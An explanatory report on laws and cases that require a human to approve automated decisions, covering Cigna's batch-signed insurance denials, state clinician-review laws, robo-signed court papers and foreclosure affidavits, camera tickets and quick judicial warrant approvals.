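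The United States and Russia have resisted an agreement. In November 2025 both voted against a resolution urging governments to finish the elements of one, which a committee of the UN General Assembly passed by 156 votes to 5. The group negotiating under the convention had a mandate to report to a review conference in November 2026.

Even most of the stricter proposals do not require human approval for each attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, recommended in 2021 that states ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those designed to attack people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, with human supervision and a way to switch the weapon off. The negotiators' draft has used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". As with the Pentagon's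 "appropriate levels of human judgment", governments can disagree about whether this requires a person to approve each target for a particular weapon.

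## Doctors' sign-off on health insurance denials

Many American states let an insurer's software approve a claim but require a licensed clinician to make any denial for lack of medical necessity. A treatment is medically necessary, roughly, if accepted clinical standards support it for that patient's condition. Insurers may judge this before treatment, when a doctor asks for prior authorization, or afterwards, when the doctor sends a bill. Federal rules impose a similar requirement on Medicare Advantage plans. These private plans cover more than half of the people in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for those over 65.

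California's Health and Safety Code, as amended by *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), lets a health plan's ordinary staff approve a doctor's request, but only a physician or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues may "deny or modify" one.

### Why the rule covers only denials

The rule requires a human act only for denials, the outcome that harms the patient. Insurers can automate approvals as much as they like, but each denial takes some of a clinician's time. This makes sense because whoever pays for the care saves money on each denial and so may be tempted to deny too much. In signal detection terms, the rule pushes insurers towards approval without making anyone better at telling necessary from unnecessary care. The drawback is that software can approve a useless or harmful procedure without anyone looking at it.

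Slowing denials helps a patient only if the insurer pays in the meantime, and a patient who needs prior authorization gets no treatment while the request waits for a clinician. California therefore gives plans five business days to decide once they have the information they need, or 72 hours in urgent cases. The state can fine a plan that misses a deadline, but the request is not automatically approved under that section of the law.

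### How Cigna's PxDx system worked

Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, had its doctors spend very little time on each denial. In March 2023 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, and The Capitol Forum described the insurer's PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") system in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. The article drew on company documents and interviews with former employees.

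Alan Muney, a former paediatrician who joined Cigna in 2010, and his team listed the illnesses for which Cigna would accept certain tests and procedures. When a bill arrived, software checked whether the diagnosis code was on the list for that procedure. If it was, Cigna paid automatically, one of the reporters on the story told OPB, Oregon's public broadcaster. Otherwise, the software sent the claim to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. According to former employees, medical directors signed denials of these claims in batches without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, adding that 50 denials took ten seconds.

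The company's documents showed that its doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February, which would have taken about 40 hours at that average. Another denied more than 80,000 and a third more than 63,000. If the total covers the same two months, these three doctors signed almost nine in ten of the denials.

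Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases. No published figures show how often a medical director overruled the software.

### How batch signing made more denials worthwhile

Before PxDx, the cost of reviewing claims kept Cigna from denying many cheap ones. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, which a nurse screened and a medical director reviewed, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Muney said that paying low-cost claims was cheaper than reviewing them.

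In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. At the time, the company was paying every claim for this test without looking at the patient's file. Officials estimated that adding it would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. If an individual review had cost $200, reviewing those claims would have cost more than the company expected to save. Cigna added the test, although a company presentation included a warning about "a negative customer experience".

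Requiring a doctor's sign-off had therefore limited how many claims an insurer could cheaply deny, and Cigna removed that limit by shortening the doctor's review. Reviewing each of the 300,000 denials for five minutes would have taken 25,000 hours, or the full-time work of more than 70 doctors for two months. Muney acknowledged that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors, and called it inefficient.

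### Cigna's account

Cigna disputes this account. In a press release on 27 July 2023, three days after patients sued, it said that PxDx sped up payments to doctors for a small number of fairly cheap procedures (Cigna, 2023). A longer statement on its website says that the system covers about 50 procedures and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. Cigna also says that denials through PxDx make up less than 1% of all its claims, that the review does not stop anyone from getting care because it happens after treatment, and that the doctor can resubmit the claim with a corrected code.

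If the 300,000 denials were the remaining 6%, the system checked about five million claims in those two months and paid 4.7 million of them without any human decision. The two figures may come from different periods, but they give an idea of how much an insurer can automate when only denials need a doctor's sign-off. The main complaint still applies despite the 94% approval rate, because Cigna had been paying every claim for the nerve test, and even a system that approved most of those claims would have produced thousands of new denials.

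Cigna says that doctors and hospitals in its network should not bill patients for services denied through PxDx. In those cases the provider bears the cost of the denial, and the patient may lose nothing. Patients who go outside the network do not have this protection.

The two sides also disagree about what the medical directors did. The *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) is a court filing in which both sides summarised their cases. In it, Cigna's lawyers wrote that medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information" before approving a denial. They called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gave no alternative. They did not say that the doctors read the patients' medical records, so their description is closer to the former employees' account than it first appears.

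### The lawsuits over PxDx

In July 2023, six patients sued Cigna in federal court in Sacramento, hoping to represent everyone whose claims it had denied through PxDx. Their policies promised that "a Medical Director" would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the system.

Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument on 31 March 2025 in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*. He held that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the policies. The FCC's bureau had accepted a button press for text messages in 2020, but it was deciding only whether a person had dialled, whereas Cigna had promised that a doctor would make a decision.

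At that stage the judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so he did not find that Cigna's doctors had worked this way. He also narrowed the case. Cigna submitted evidence that three of the six patients had never had a claim denied through PxDx, and those patients offered nothing to contradict it. He dismissed every patient's claim for the unpaid benefits, because none had identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment.

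The two surviving claims are that Cigna breached its duties under ERISA, the federal law on employers' benefit plans, and that it broke California's unfair competition law by ignoring the state's rule that only a clinician may deny care as unnecessary.

According to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), one of the three remaining patients left the case on 12 August 2026, leaving Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch. Only Dababneh still has a claim under California law, because the judge ruled that Rentsch brought his too late. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August, reports that Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The lawyers are sharing witnesses with *Snyder*, a similar class action in Connecticut. They proposed giving the patients until 29 October to ask the judge to let them represent a class, with the last brief on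 that question due in March 2027. The trial, already set for 30 November 2027, may be the first time anyone tests the 1.2-second figure in court.

### California's SB 1120

California's clinician rule is older than SB 1120, and the patients suing Cigna rely on the earlier version. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, adds that software "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" based on medical necessity. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2024), this addition is consistent with federal guidance for Medicare Advantage plans.

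SB 1120 also requires the clinician to decide "by reviewing and considering" the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's clinical history "as applicable", and the individual circumstances. A medical director who saw only two codes and a coverage policy would struggle to meet that standard, although an insurer could argue that the history was not "applicable" to a cheap blood test.

SB 1120 applies to reviews both before and after treatment, and to any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool". Because of the words "other software tool", an insurer would not escape the law by denying that its software is an "algorithm". Cigna (2025) made that denial about PxDx in its formal answer to the lawsuit, while admitting that it had used the process to determine whether services were medically necessary.

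California's Department of Managed Health Care can fine a health plan for each failure to comply with the law, and must check compliance in its periodic inspections. A health plan that wilfully violates the law commits a crime. A denial sent to a doctor must also give the name and direct telephone number of the clinician responsible. This lets the doctor argue with that person, though a clinician who had signed 60,000 denials in a month could not take many such calls.

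In May 2025, the state's other regulator of health coverage, the California Department of Insurance, issued guidance titled *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management*. The guidance mostly repeats the statute and confirms that inspectors may examine the tools. It does not set a minimum review time or tell insurers to record which documents the clinician opened. Without such records, an inspector would find it hard to distinguish a clinician who considered the patient's history from one who only clicked to sign off.

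### Arizona and other states

The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), in force since July 2026, addresses batch signing more directly. Before an insurer denies a claim or a prior authorization for lack of medical necessity, its medical director must "individually review the denial" and use "independent medical judgment". The director may not base the decision "solely" on a recommendation from another person or system.

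The word "individually" seems to rule out signing 50 denials at once. But the law doesn't define a review, and a doctor who glanced at each claim for two seconds could say he or she had not relied "solely" on the software. The bill contains no penalty, so enforcement depends on the general powers of the state's insurance regulator.

The House had passed a stronger version, published by the Arizona Legislature, that would have banned the use of AI to deny any claim involving medical judgement. Senators also removed denials of experimental treatment from the review requirement, according to a fact sheet from the Arizona Senate (2025).

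Since September 2025, a medical director in Arizona no longer has to physically sign a denial of prior authorization, according to ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules*. The insurer must still record which director was responsible, so Arizona kept the accountability that a signature provides while asking for more judgement.

Other states differ mainly in how much of the decision they let software make. Under Nebraska's law, in force since January 2026, an AI algorithm may not be the sole basis for a denial, so a brief human check might be enough to comply. Texas went further in 2025 by prohibiting automated systems from making an adverse decision "wholly or partly". Read literally, this wording could cover software that picks out the claims for a doctor to deny. The Texas insurance commissioner may also audit how reviewers use automated systems. Maryland's 2025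 law resembles California's.

None of these state laws covers everyone with private insurance. Many large employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to process the claims, and ERISA generally stops states from regulating these plans. Such plans cover more than 60% of Americans who have insurance through their own job. For these workers, a promise in the plan documents, like the one in the Cigna case, may offer more protection than a state law.

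### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Medicare is testing a similar division of work in its Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, which began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington and is due to run for six years. The model applies to traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors directly and has rarely required prior authorization.

The pilot covers a short list of services that Medicare considers prone to waste, including skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for knee arthritis. A doctor can request approval in advance or let the reviewers examine the claim before Medicare pays it. A technology company in each state uses AI and other software to assess requests, but only a licensed clinician may refuse one. Doctors may resubmit a refused request as often as they like.

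Under WISeR, Medicare pays each company a share of the spending that its reviews avoid, adjusted for the quality of its work. The company earns more when its clinicians refuse more, and its costs fall when they decide faster. Cigna says that its savings go to its clients and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. By these descriptions, the incentive to deny is stronger in WISeR.

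Wrongful refusals save as much money as correct ones, so lower spending on the listed services would not show that the clinicians were exercising judgement. Medicare could learn more by having independent doctors re-examine a random sample of refusals. It could also publish how long the original reviewers spent and how often they overruled the software.

### Appeals and the error rate

Appeals are the usual way to correct a wrongful denial, but few patients use them. Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, told ProPublica that an insurer could save money by denying everything and seeing "which ones come back on appeal".

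Josh Becker, the state senator who wrote SB 1120, gave an even lower figure. West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025) quotes him as saying that insurers across the country denied more than 49 million claims in 2021 and that customers appealed fewer than 0.2% of them. His source was KFF, a health research organisation. Its data cover only plans sold on the federal marketplace, HealthCare.gov. KFF also found that insurers cited medical necessity for only about 2% of those plans' in-network denials. The clinician rule would not have applied to most of the rest, which insurers attributed to reasons such as excluded services and missing authorizations.

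When few patients appeal, the share of appeals that succeed is a poor measure of the share of denials that were wrong, though people often use it as one. A lawsuit filed against UnitedHealth in November 2023 alleged that the company's software for predicting how long patients would need nursing care had a 90% error rate, because more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. The same complaint estimated that about 0.2% of patients appealed. At that rate, 1,000 denials would lead to about two appeals, and the outcomes of those two are almost no evidence of whether the other 998 denials were wrong.

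In 2023, according to KFF, Medicare Advantage plans fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests for prior authorization. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of these denials, and the plans reversed 81.7% of those appealed. Of every 1,000 denials, then, 117 were appealed and about 96 were reversed. Even with this many cases, the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from under 10%, if all 883 unappealed denials were correct, to about 98%, if all 883 were incorrect.

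People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, an expensive treatment at stake or a doctor willing to do the paperwork, so appealed denials are not a representative sample of all denials. Some denials are reversed because of a document the first reviewer never had. The original decision may then have been reasonable given the information available, even though the patient should have received the treatment. An insurer that upholds its own denial may also be wrong.

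An audit of randomly chosen denials avoids the first problem. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department published a review of denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage companies issued during one week of June 2019. Physicians and coding experts examined 250 prior authorization denials and 250 payment denials. They found that 13% of the prior authorization denials were for care that met Medicare's coverage rules, and 18% of the payment denials were for claims the companies should have paid. That 13% error rate is far below the share of appeals that succeed, but applied to the 3.2 million denials of 2023, it would mean more than 400,000 were wrongful.

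The audit also gives a reason not to expect too much from human review. Most of the wrongful denials of payment came from mistakes by people processing claims by hand, such as overlooking a document, or from faults in the companies' systems.

Requiring a clinician's review also hasn't stopped denials from increasing. NFP, an insurance broker, cites a 2024 US Senate committee report that linked claims software to a surge in denials of post-acute care, the nursing and rehabilitation that patients receive after leaving hospital. The report found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for such care in its Medicare Advantage plans rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, although Medicare already required a suitable professional to review these denials. The higher rate doesn't prove that more of the denials were wrong.

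### Which denials need a doctor's judgement

Insurers reply that a doctor gains nothing by reading at length when a bill simply fails to match a published policy. Whether they are right depends on the reason for the denial:

| Reason for denial | What settles it | Would the patient's record help? |
|---|---|---|
| The procedure code is missing or invalid | The bill | No |
| The policy excludes the service | The policy | Rarely |
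| The diagnosis code is not on the insurer's list | The list, if the code describes the patient fully | Sometimes |
| The patient no longer needs nursing care | The patient's condition | Yes |

The insurers' argument is sound for the first two kinds of denial, which usually need no clinician, but PxDx handled the third kind. A doctor who sees only the codes and the policy can do little more than repeat the software's comparison, so taking a minute instead of 1.2 seconds would rarely change the result. The officers who approved the strike on the school in Minab had the same difficulty because their file lacked the crucial fact.

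Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had persistent bone pain, and in the autumn of 2021 his own doctor ordered a $350 vitamin D test, which found a deficiency. Cigna denied the claim through PxDx. Cigna says in its statement that more than 200 diagnosis codes justify such a test, but doctors often order diagnostic tests to find conditions that nobody has yet diagnosed, and the code on a claim can leave those conditions out.

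When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. This doctor had apparently checked the records but missed the purpose of the test. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test, and the company paid. That reviewer relied partly on the test's result, which van Terheyden's doctor could not have known when ordering it, so the decision does not fully settle whether the symptoms alone justified the test.

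Cigna also compares PxDx with Medicare, which it says rejects bills that lack an approved diagnosis code. ProPublica wrote that Medicare's automatic system stops wrongly coded claims but does not refuse payment on medical grounds. Cigna's account is more accurate, since Medicare's contractors publish lists of accepted diagnoses for many tests, including vitamin D tests, and use them to deny claims automatically. But Medicare does not tell patients that a doctor considered their case, whereas van Terheyden's letter carried a medical director's signature.

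An insurer could send a mismatched claim back to the treating doctor and ask for a better code or a short explanation before calling the test unnecessary. Its medical directors would then review fewer cases, with more information about each. This would add work for doctors' offices, and some would give up on a $350 bill. The insurer would therefore still need to audit a random sample of claims that nobody resubmitted.

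## Signatures on mass-produced legal papers

Software can prepare thousands of court papers a day, but a named person still has to sign each one. The signature certifies that the signer looked into the facts, so a lawyer or bank employee who signs papers without reading them may deceive the court. When somebody challenges a signature, lawyers can question the signer under oath and obtain the computer records. These disputes have therefore produced unusually precise evidence of how people behave when a rule requires a human act for each document.

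### Meaningful attorney involvement

The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act of 1977 (FDCPA) forbids American debt collectors to mislead debtors, and in particular to imply falsely that a communication comes from a lawyer. The Act sets no standard for how carefully a lawyer must look at a case, but courts derived one from the ban on deception. A lawyer's signature implies that a lawyer has considered the case, so it misleads the debtor if no lawyer has.

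The leading case is *Clomon v. Jackson* (1993), which the federal judge Kevin McNulty summarised in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP* (2014). A collection agency was pursuing a debt of $9.42 for a magazine publisher. Its lawyer, Jackson, had approved a form letter and the computer procedure for sending it. The agency then sent about a million letters a year for the publisher, each with a copy of his signature. Jackson did not see the individual letters or review the debtors' files. The Second Circuit held that a lawyer's signature implies that the lawyer "formed an opinion about how to manage the case", and that mass-produced letters with such a signature will almost always be misleading.

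In *Avila v. Rubin* (1996), the Seventh Circuit explained why debt collectors want a lawyer's signature. An unsophisticated consumer who hears from a lawyer "knows the price of poker has just gone up". A collector who profits from that fear must therefore have a lawyer professionally involved in the debtor's file.

Unlike Jackson, the lawyer in *Nielson v. Dickerson* (2002) looked at nearly every account before its letter went out, though perhaps only for a few seconds. The Seventh Circuit still ruled against him, because he had only checked the creditor's data for gaps and errors and had not assessed for himself whether each debt was valid.

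Some firms tried to avoid the problem by stating in their letters that no lawyer had reviewed the account. The Second Circuit accepted a clear disclaimer in 2005. In 2011 the Third Circuit rejected one printed on the back of a law firm's letter because it contradicted the message on the front. McNulty compared letters with these disclaimers to René Magritte's painting of a pipe with the caption "This is not a pipe".

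Narita objects in *Why the Meaningful Involvement Doctrine Should Not Exist Under the FDCPA* that courts have expanded the Act's simple rule about who sent a letter into a rule about how lawyers must work. The objection is somewhat persuasive in a case like *Nielson*, where a lawyer did look at the accounts and send the letters, but much less so in *Clomon*, where the lawyer had nothing to do with any particular letter.

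### Four seconds in *Bock v. Pressler & Pressler*

McNulty had to decide whether the doctrine also covered a complaint, the document that begins a lawsuit. Midland Funding, which had bought Daniel Bock's credit card debt, hired the New Jersey law firm Pressler and Pressler to collect $8,021.57 from him.

Midland sent the firm the debtor's details electronically. Staff who were not lawyers checked that nothing was missing, and software screened out debtors who had died, gone bankrupt or had no verifiable address. Other staff checked that the deadline for suing had not passed. The firm then filled in a standard one-page complaint and put it in an electronic queue for Ralph Gulko, the lawyer who approved its New Jersey complaints. One of Gulko's two screens showed the complaint, and the other showed a summary of the data and any warnings. If the two matched and he saw no warnings, he typed "GD",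 for "good", which added his electronic signature.

On 20 October 2011, Gulko had Bock's complaint open for four seconds. He reviewed 673 complaints that day and approved 663 of them, or 98.5%. At four seconds each, reviewing them all would have taken 45 minutes. He usually reviewed 300 to 400 a day, and sometimes as many as 1,000.

McNulty did not object to the automation and wrote that the Act does not "mandate drudgery". He held that a signed complaint is misleading unless the lawyer has both drafted or carefully reviewed it and made a reasonable inquiry into whether the facts and the law support it, and Gulko had done neither.

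The firm's failure to check the facts mattered more than the four seconds Gulko spent on his review. The complaint's first claim was that Midland owned the debt, but nobody at the firm had read the agreement that transferred the debt to Midland, or Bock's contract with the bank. Gulko could not have learned from his two screens whether the claim was true, however long he looked at them. McNulty said he might have given the four seconds less weight if Gulko had learned what those documents contained in some other way.

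The firm argued that nothing in the complaint was false. McNulty replied that the complaint falsely implied that a lawyer had been meaningfully involved. Bock, who had settled Midland's lawsuit for $3,000, could therefore win without showing that he owed nothing.

Bock's damages were $1,000, the most the Act allows an individual who proves no actual loss. The firm appealed, and while the appeal was pending the Supreme Court held in *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016) that a plaintiff must have suffered a concrete harm to sue in federal court, and that a violation of a statute's procedures is not enough by itself. The Third Circuit vacated Bock's judgment that July and sent the case back. In a second opinion, *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP* (2017), McNulty found that the Act gives debtors a substantive right not to be deceived, and reinstated the judgment. In 2021 the Supreme Court took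 a stricter view of concrete harm in *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, so a debtor whose only complaint is a hurried signature may now find it harder to sue in federal court.

### The Hanna law firm

A public agency can sue without showing that it suffered harm. In July 2014 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, sued Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, a Georgia law firm that did only debt collection. The CFPB alleged that the firm had filed more than 350,000 collection lawsuits in Georgia between 2009 and 2013. JD Supra's *CFPB Settles with Debt Collection Mill* reports that the firm employed eight to 16 lawyers, along with hundreds of other staff. That is about 22,000 to 44,000 suits per lawyer.

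One lawyer at the firm allegedly signed more than 130,000 lawsuits in two years, or about 1,300 a week, according to Goodwin's *CFPB Settles with Law Firm Over Alleged Abusive Debt Collection Practices* (2015). If the firm filed at a steady rate, this lawyer signed most of its suits during those two years. The complaint, CFPB (2014), compared the firm to a factory and said that it expected its lawyers to spend less than a minute on each suit. At a full minute each, 130,000 suits would take about 2,170 hours, or about half of one lawyer's working hours over two years. At ten minutes each, the firm would have needed more than five full-time lawyers over the same period.

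According to the CFPB, the firm dismissed over 40,000 Georgia suits between 2009 and 2014. The agency believed the firm often did so because it could not substantiate its claims. The dismissals equal roughly one in nine of the suits the firm filed, though the two counts cover slightly different periods and a firm can also drop a suit because the debtor has paid.

The firm settled in December 2015 and paid a $3.1 million penalty. It denied the allegations and said it wanted to end the "relentless expense and uncertainty" of the litigation, American Banker's *Hanna & Associates Agrees to End Collection Lawsuit Mill Case* reported. The order barred the firm from suing anyone unless its lawyers had reviewed specific documents about the debt, and required it to keep a record of each review.

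In 2016 the CFPB took similar action against Pressler and Pressler, the firm that had sued Bock. The CFPB found that the firm's lawyers generally spent less than a few minutes on a case before suing, and sometimes less than 30 seconds. The firm and two partners paid $1 million, and a debt buyer they worked for paid $1.5 million, according to the CFPB's *New Century Financial Services, Inc*.

### Attempts to define enough involvement

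In May 2019 the CFPB proposed a safe harbour that would protect lawyers from claims of inadequate involvement. To qualify, a lawyer would personally have to draft or review the court paper, review the information behind it, and conclude that the facts and the law supported it. These steps closely resembled McNulty's test. The proposal did not specify how long the review should take or which documents the lawyer must read.

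The CFPB dropped the idea from its 2020 final rule, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *The CFPB's Final Collections Rule* (2020) notes. NASCUS's *Final debt collection communications rule issued* (2020) quotes the agency's explanation that it had received "questions and comments from many stakeholders". Courts therefore still decide case by case.

The Second Circuit has declined to set a minimum time for a lawyer's review. It tells judges to consider what information the lawyer reviewed, how long the review took, and whether the lawyer exercised any legal judgment. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Second Circuit Affirms Judgment in Favor of Law Firm* (2023) reports that a collection firm won under this test because its lawyer had meaningfully reviewed the account. In 2018, after a trial, a federal judge in Ohio ruled against the CFPB in its case against the law firm Weltman, Weinberg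 & Reis.

A lawyer could easily satisfy a minimum time requirement by leaving each file open until a timer ran out. But a test with several factors leaves an honest firm unsure how much work is enough. The Hanna order is more practical because it specifies the documents and requires a record, so an inspector can check whether the lawyer opened them.

### Foreclosure affidavits

In about half the American states, a lender must go to court to take a borrower's house. To win without a trial, it usually files an affidavit, a sworn statement in which an employee confirms from personal knowledge of the records that the borrower has defaulted and owes a certain sum. The employee signs in front of a notary. Foreclosures surged after 2007, and the companies that handled mortgages gave the signing to small teams. Borrowers' lawyers questioned some of these employees under oath. The last column of the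 table shows the most time each person could have spent on a document if they did nothing else all day.

| Signer and company | Documents signed, by their own testimony | Most time per document |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey Stephan, GMAC Mortgage | About 10,000 a month | 1 minute |
| Xee Moua, Wells Fargo | Up to 500 a day | 1 minute |
| Renee Hertzler, Bank of America | 7,000 to 8,000 a month | About 1 minute 20 seconds |
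| Erica Johnson-Seck, OneWest | About 750 a week | 3 minutes 12 seconds |
| Beth Cottrell, JPMorgan Chase | 18,000 a month, by a team of eight | 4 minutes 30 seconds |

The actual times were probably much shorter. Johnson-Seck testified that she spent about 30 seconds on each document, a sixth of the time her workload allowed.

The practice became a national scandal largely because of a foreclosure case in rural Maine. Thomas Cox, a retired lawyer volunteering for a legal aid group, was defending the homeowner, Nicolle Bradbury, and questioned Stephan in June 2010. Stephan admitted that he did not read the affidavits in full or check the documents attached to them, and that no notary was present when he signed. GMAC suspended evictions in 23 states that September. Other large banks soon halted foreclosures, and the attorneys general of all 50 states began a joint investigation.

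The banks replied that nearly all the borrowers had stopped paying, so the foreclosures were justified even though the affidavits were defective. This was probably true in most cases, but a court that relies on an affidavit has no other evidence to identify the exceptions.

In February 2012, Bank of America, Wells Fargo, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Ally (GMAC's parent) agreed to a settlement of about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states. Roughly $5 billion was cash, and the rest was relief for borrowers, such as reducing what they owed. The settlement covered false signatures as well as other misconduct, including the mishandling of requests for easier loan terms. The settlement required signers to review the records themselves and prohibited bonuses that rewarded speed over care. An independent monitor oversaw tests of sample affidavits from the banks.

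Few individuals faced punishment. The best-known exception is Lorraine Brown, who ran the document company DocX and received a five-year prison sentence in 2013. Her employees had signed other people's names on mortgage papers, which is more obviously false than signing one's own name without reading the document.

### Traffic tickets from cameras

Many American states require a police officer to look at a red-light camera's pictures before the car's owner gets a ticket. Two Florida cases concerned how much of the work a private company could do before the officer saw the pictures.

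In Hollywood, Florida, a contractor called American Traffic Solutions screened the images and forwarded only those that met the city's criteria to an officer. When the officer had reviewed an image and clicked "Accept", the company's computers produced the ticket, added the officer's electronic signature and posted it. In *City of Hollywood v. Arem* (2014), a Florida appeals court ruled this unlawful. State law let a contractor review images but allowed only an officer to issue a ticket, and the judges thought the city had handed that power to the company.

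The Florida Supreme Court disagreed in *Jimenez v. State* (2018), a case about a similar system in the city of Aventura. It held that a company may review and sort the images under the city's written guidelines, as long as a trained officer then decides whether there is probable cause for a ticket.

The later decision makes sense if the officer's job is to protect drivers from wrongful tickets, since an image the company discards harms no driver. But an officer who sees only sorted images rarely sees a mistake, and will find it hard not to approve them out of habit. If 300 of 1,000 images show real violations, and the company forwards those 300 plus ten others by mistake, an officer who approves everything without looking will be right about 97% of the time but will ticket ten innocent drivers.

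In Baltimore, about 2,000 red-light tickets were issued with the signature of Officer James Fowler after he had died in a car crash in September 2010. The police blamed a computer error and said that other officers had reviewed the tickets. Even if they had, the signature was not evidence of who had reviewed a ticket.

The Baltimore Sun later reported that a single officer might review up to 1,200 speed-camera tickets in a day, or one every 24 seconds over an eight-hour shift. In April 2012 a camera recorded Daniel Doty's car travelling at 38 miles an hour in a 25-mile-an-hour zone. The camera's pictures and video showed the car waiting at a red light with its brake lights on, but an officer approved the $40 ticket. Unlike the people who approved the Minab strike, this officer had the evidence of the mistake on the screen.

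A city-commissioned audit found that more than 10% of the speed-camera tickets it examined from 2012 were wrong and about another quarter were questionable. City officials had claimed an error rate of less than 1%. They kept the audit secret until the Sun obtained it in January 2014. The city issued roughly 700,000 tickets in 2012, so about 70,000 drivers may have wrongly received tickets that an officer had approved. The audit does not show what share of wrong tickets the officers caught, because it covered only tickets they had approved.

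The city had already stopped using the cameras in 2013 and did not restart them until 2017. A 2014 Maryland law barred local governments from paying speed-camera contractors per ticket and made contractors liable for damages if more than 5% of their tickets in a year were wrong. The liability rule gives contractors a reason to fix a faulty camera before an officer sees its output.

### Search warrants in Utah

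Judges have more training and independence than a debt collector's lawyer or an officer working through a queue of photographs. But the roughly 120 judges in the Utah warrant study by de Figueiredo and colleagues took a median of three minutes per review and eventually approved 98% of the applications that police did not withdraw. Gulko approved almost the same share of the complaints he reviewed on the day he spent four seconds on Bock's.

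Other evidence suggests that the judges were paying some attention. They took a median of six minutes and 54 seconds to deny a warrant, but two minutes and 50 seconds to approve one. De Figueiredo and colleagues infer that judges expect to approve a warrant and finish quickly if everything looks normal. Part of the gap may be the time spent writing down a reason for a denial.

The judges generally did not spend longer on longer warrant applications, though they would have if they had read them in full. De Figueiredo and colleagues estimate that judges skimmed or only partly read at least half of the warrants they approved. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time search that allowed police to enter without knocking. The application contained nearly 2,700 words of facts, and reading them all in that time would have required a speed of about 3,500 words a minute.

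Another judge spent 39 seconds on an application that the officer had filled in wrongly. The resulting warrant authorised police to seize "a rose gold iPhone" with a clear case and a broken screen protector but did not name its owner, so read literally, it covered anybody's phone that matched. The mistake was probably harmless, but a careful reader would have noticed it.

The differences between judges are harder to justify than the short review times. Within a single district, some judges approved nearly every application and others less than 80%. Judges take turns on call, so they should receive similar applications. If they do, either the lenient judges are approving some bad warrants or the strict ones are refusing some good ones. Several officers said they sometimes waited for a more favourable judge to come on duty before submitting an application. That would send weaker cases to lenient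 judges, so the approval rates would understate the real difference in standards.

The study cannot show how many bad warrants judges approved or what share of bad applications they caught. Utah's agencies had not kept the text of denied applications, and nobody knows how many applications overall lacked probable cause. De Figueiredo and colleagues read 231 approved warrants chosen at random and found several with very thin grounds, but they did not calculate an error rate. The review times are upper limits because they include all the time the application was open. The Utah judiciary told KSL NewsRadio that the article contained inaccuracies and had problems with its methods.

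Electronic warrants do not seem to have caused the quick reviews. For a study published in 1985, when officers appeared in person, researchers observed 84 warrant proceedings and measured a median length of two minutes and 12 seconds. Electronic warrants may, however, have increased the number of applications. Utah's rose from about 27 a day in 2017 to 42 a day in January 2020. De Figueiredo and colleagues suspect that the easier process contributed, along with the growth of digital evidence and new laws requiring warrants to obtain it.

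A judge who signs too quickly risks much less than a lawyer who does. Judges are immune from lawsuits for damages over their rulings. Since *United States v. Leon* (1984), prosecutors have generally been able to use evidence from a defective warrant if the police relied on it in good faith, so a judge's careless approval may not make the prosecution lose the case.

### Whether punishment changed behaviour

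The threat of punishment gives a company a financial reason to review each paper properly only if

cost of review < chance of a penalty × size of the penalty

Suppose a lawyer's ten-minute review of each lawsuit costs $10. If the only penalty for skipping it is $1,000 in damages, more than one debtor in 100 would have to sue and win before the reviews saved the firm money. A losing firm must also pay the debtor's legal fees, so the actual threshold is lower. But a false signature is usually exposed in court only if someone challenges it, and few debtors do. Pressler and Pressler won the vast majority of its lawsuits by default because the debtors did not defend themselves, according to American Banker's *CFPB Charges Debt Collection Firm Over Robo Lawsuits*.

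The Hanna firm's $3.1 million penalty comes to about $9 for each of its 350,000 lawsuits. Under the same assumption, reviewing each lawsuit for ten minutes would have cost the firm slightly more. The penalty therefore roughly equaled what the firm might have saved by skipping those reviews, though it also had to pay its own lawyers and change its methods.

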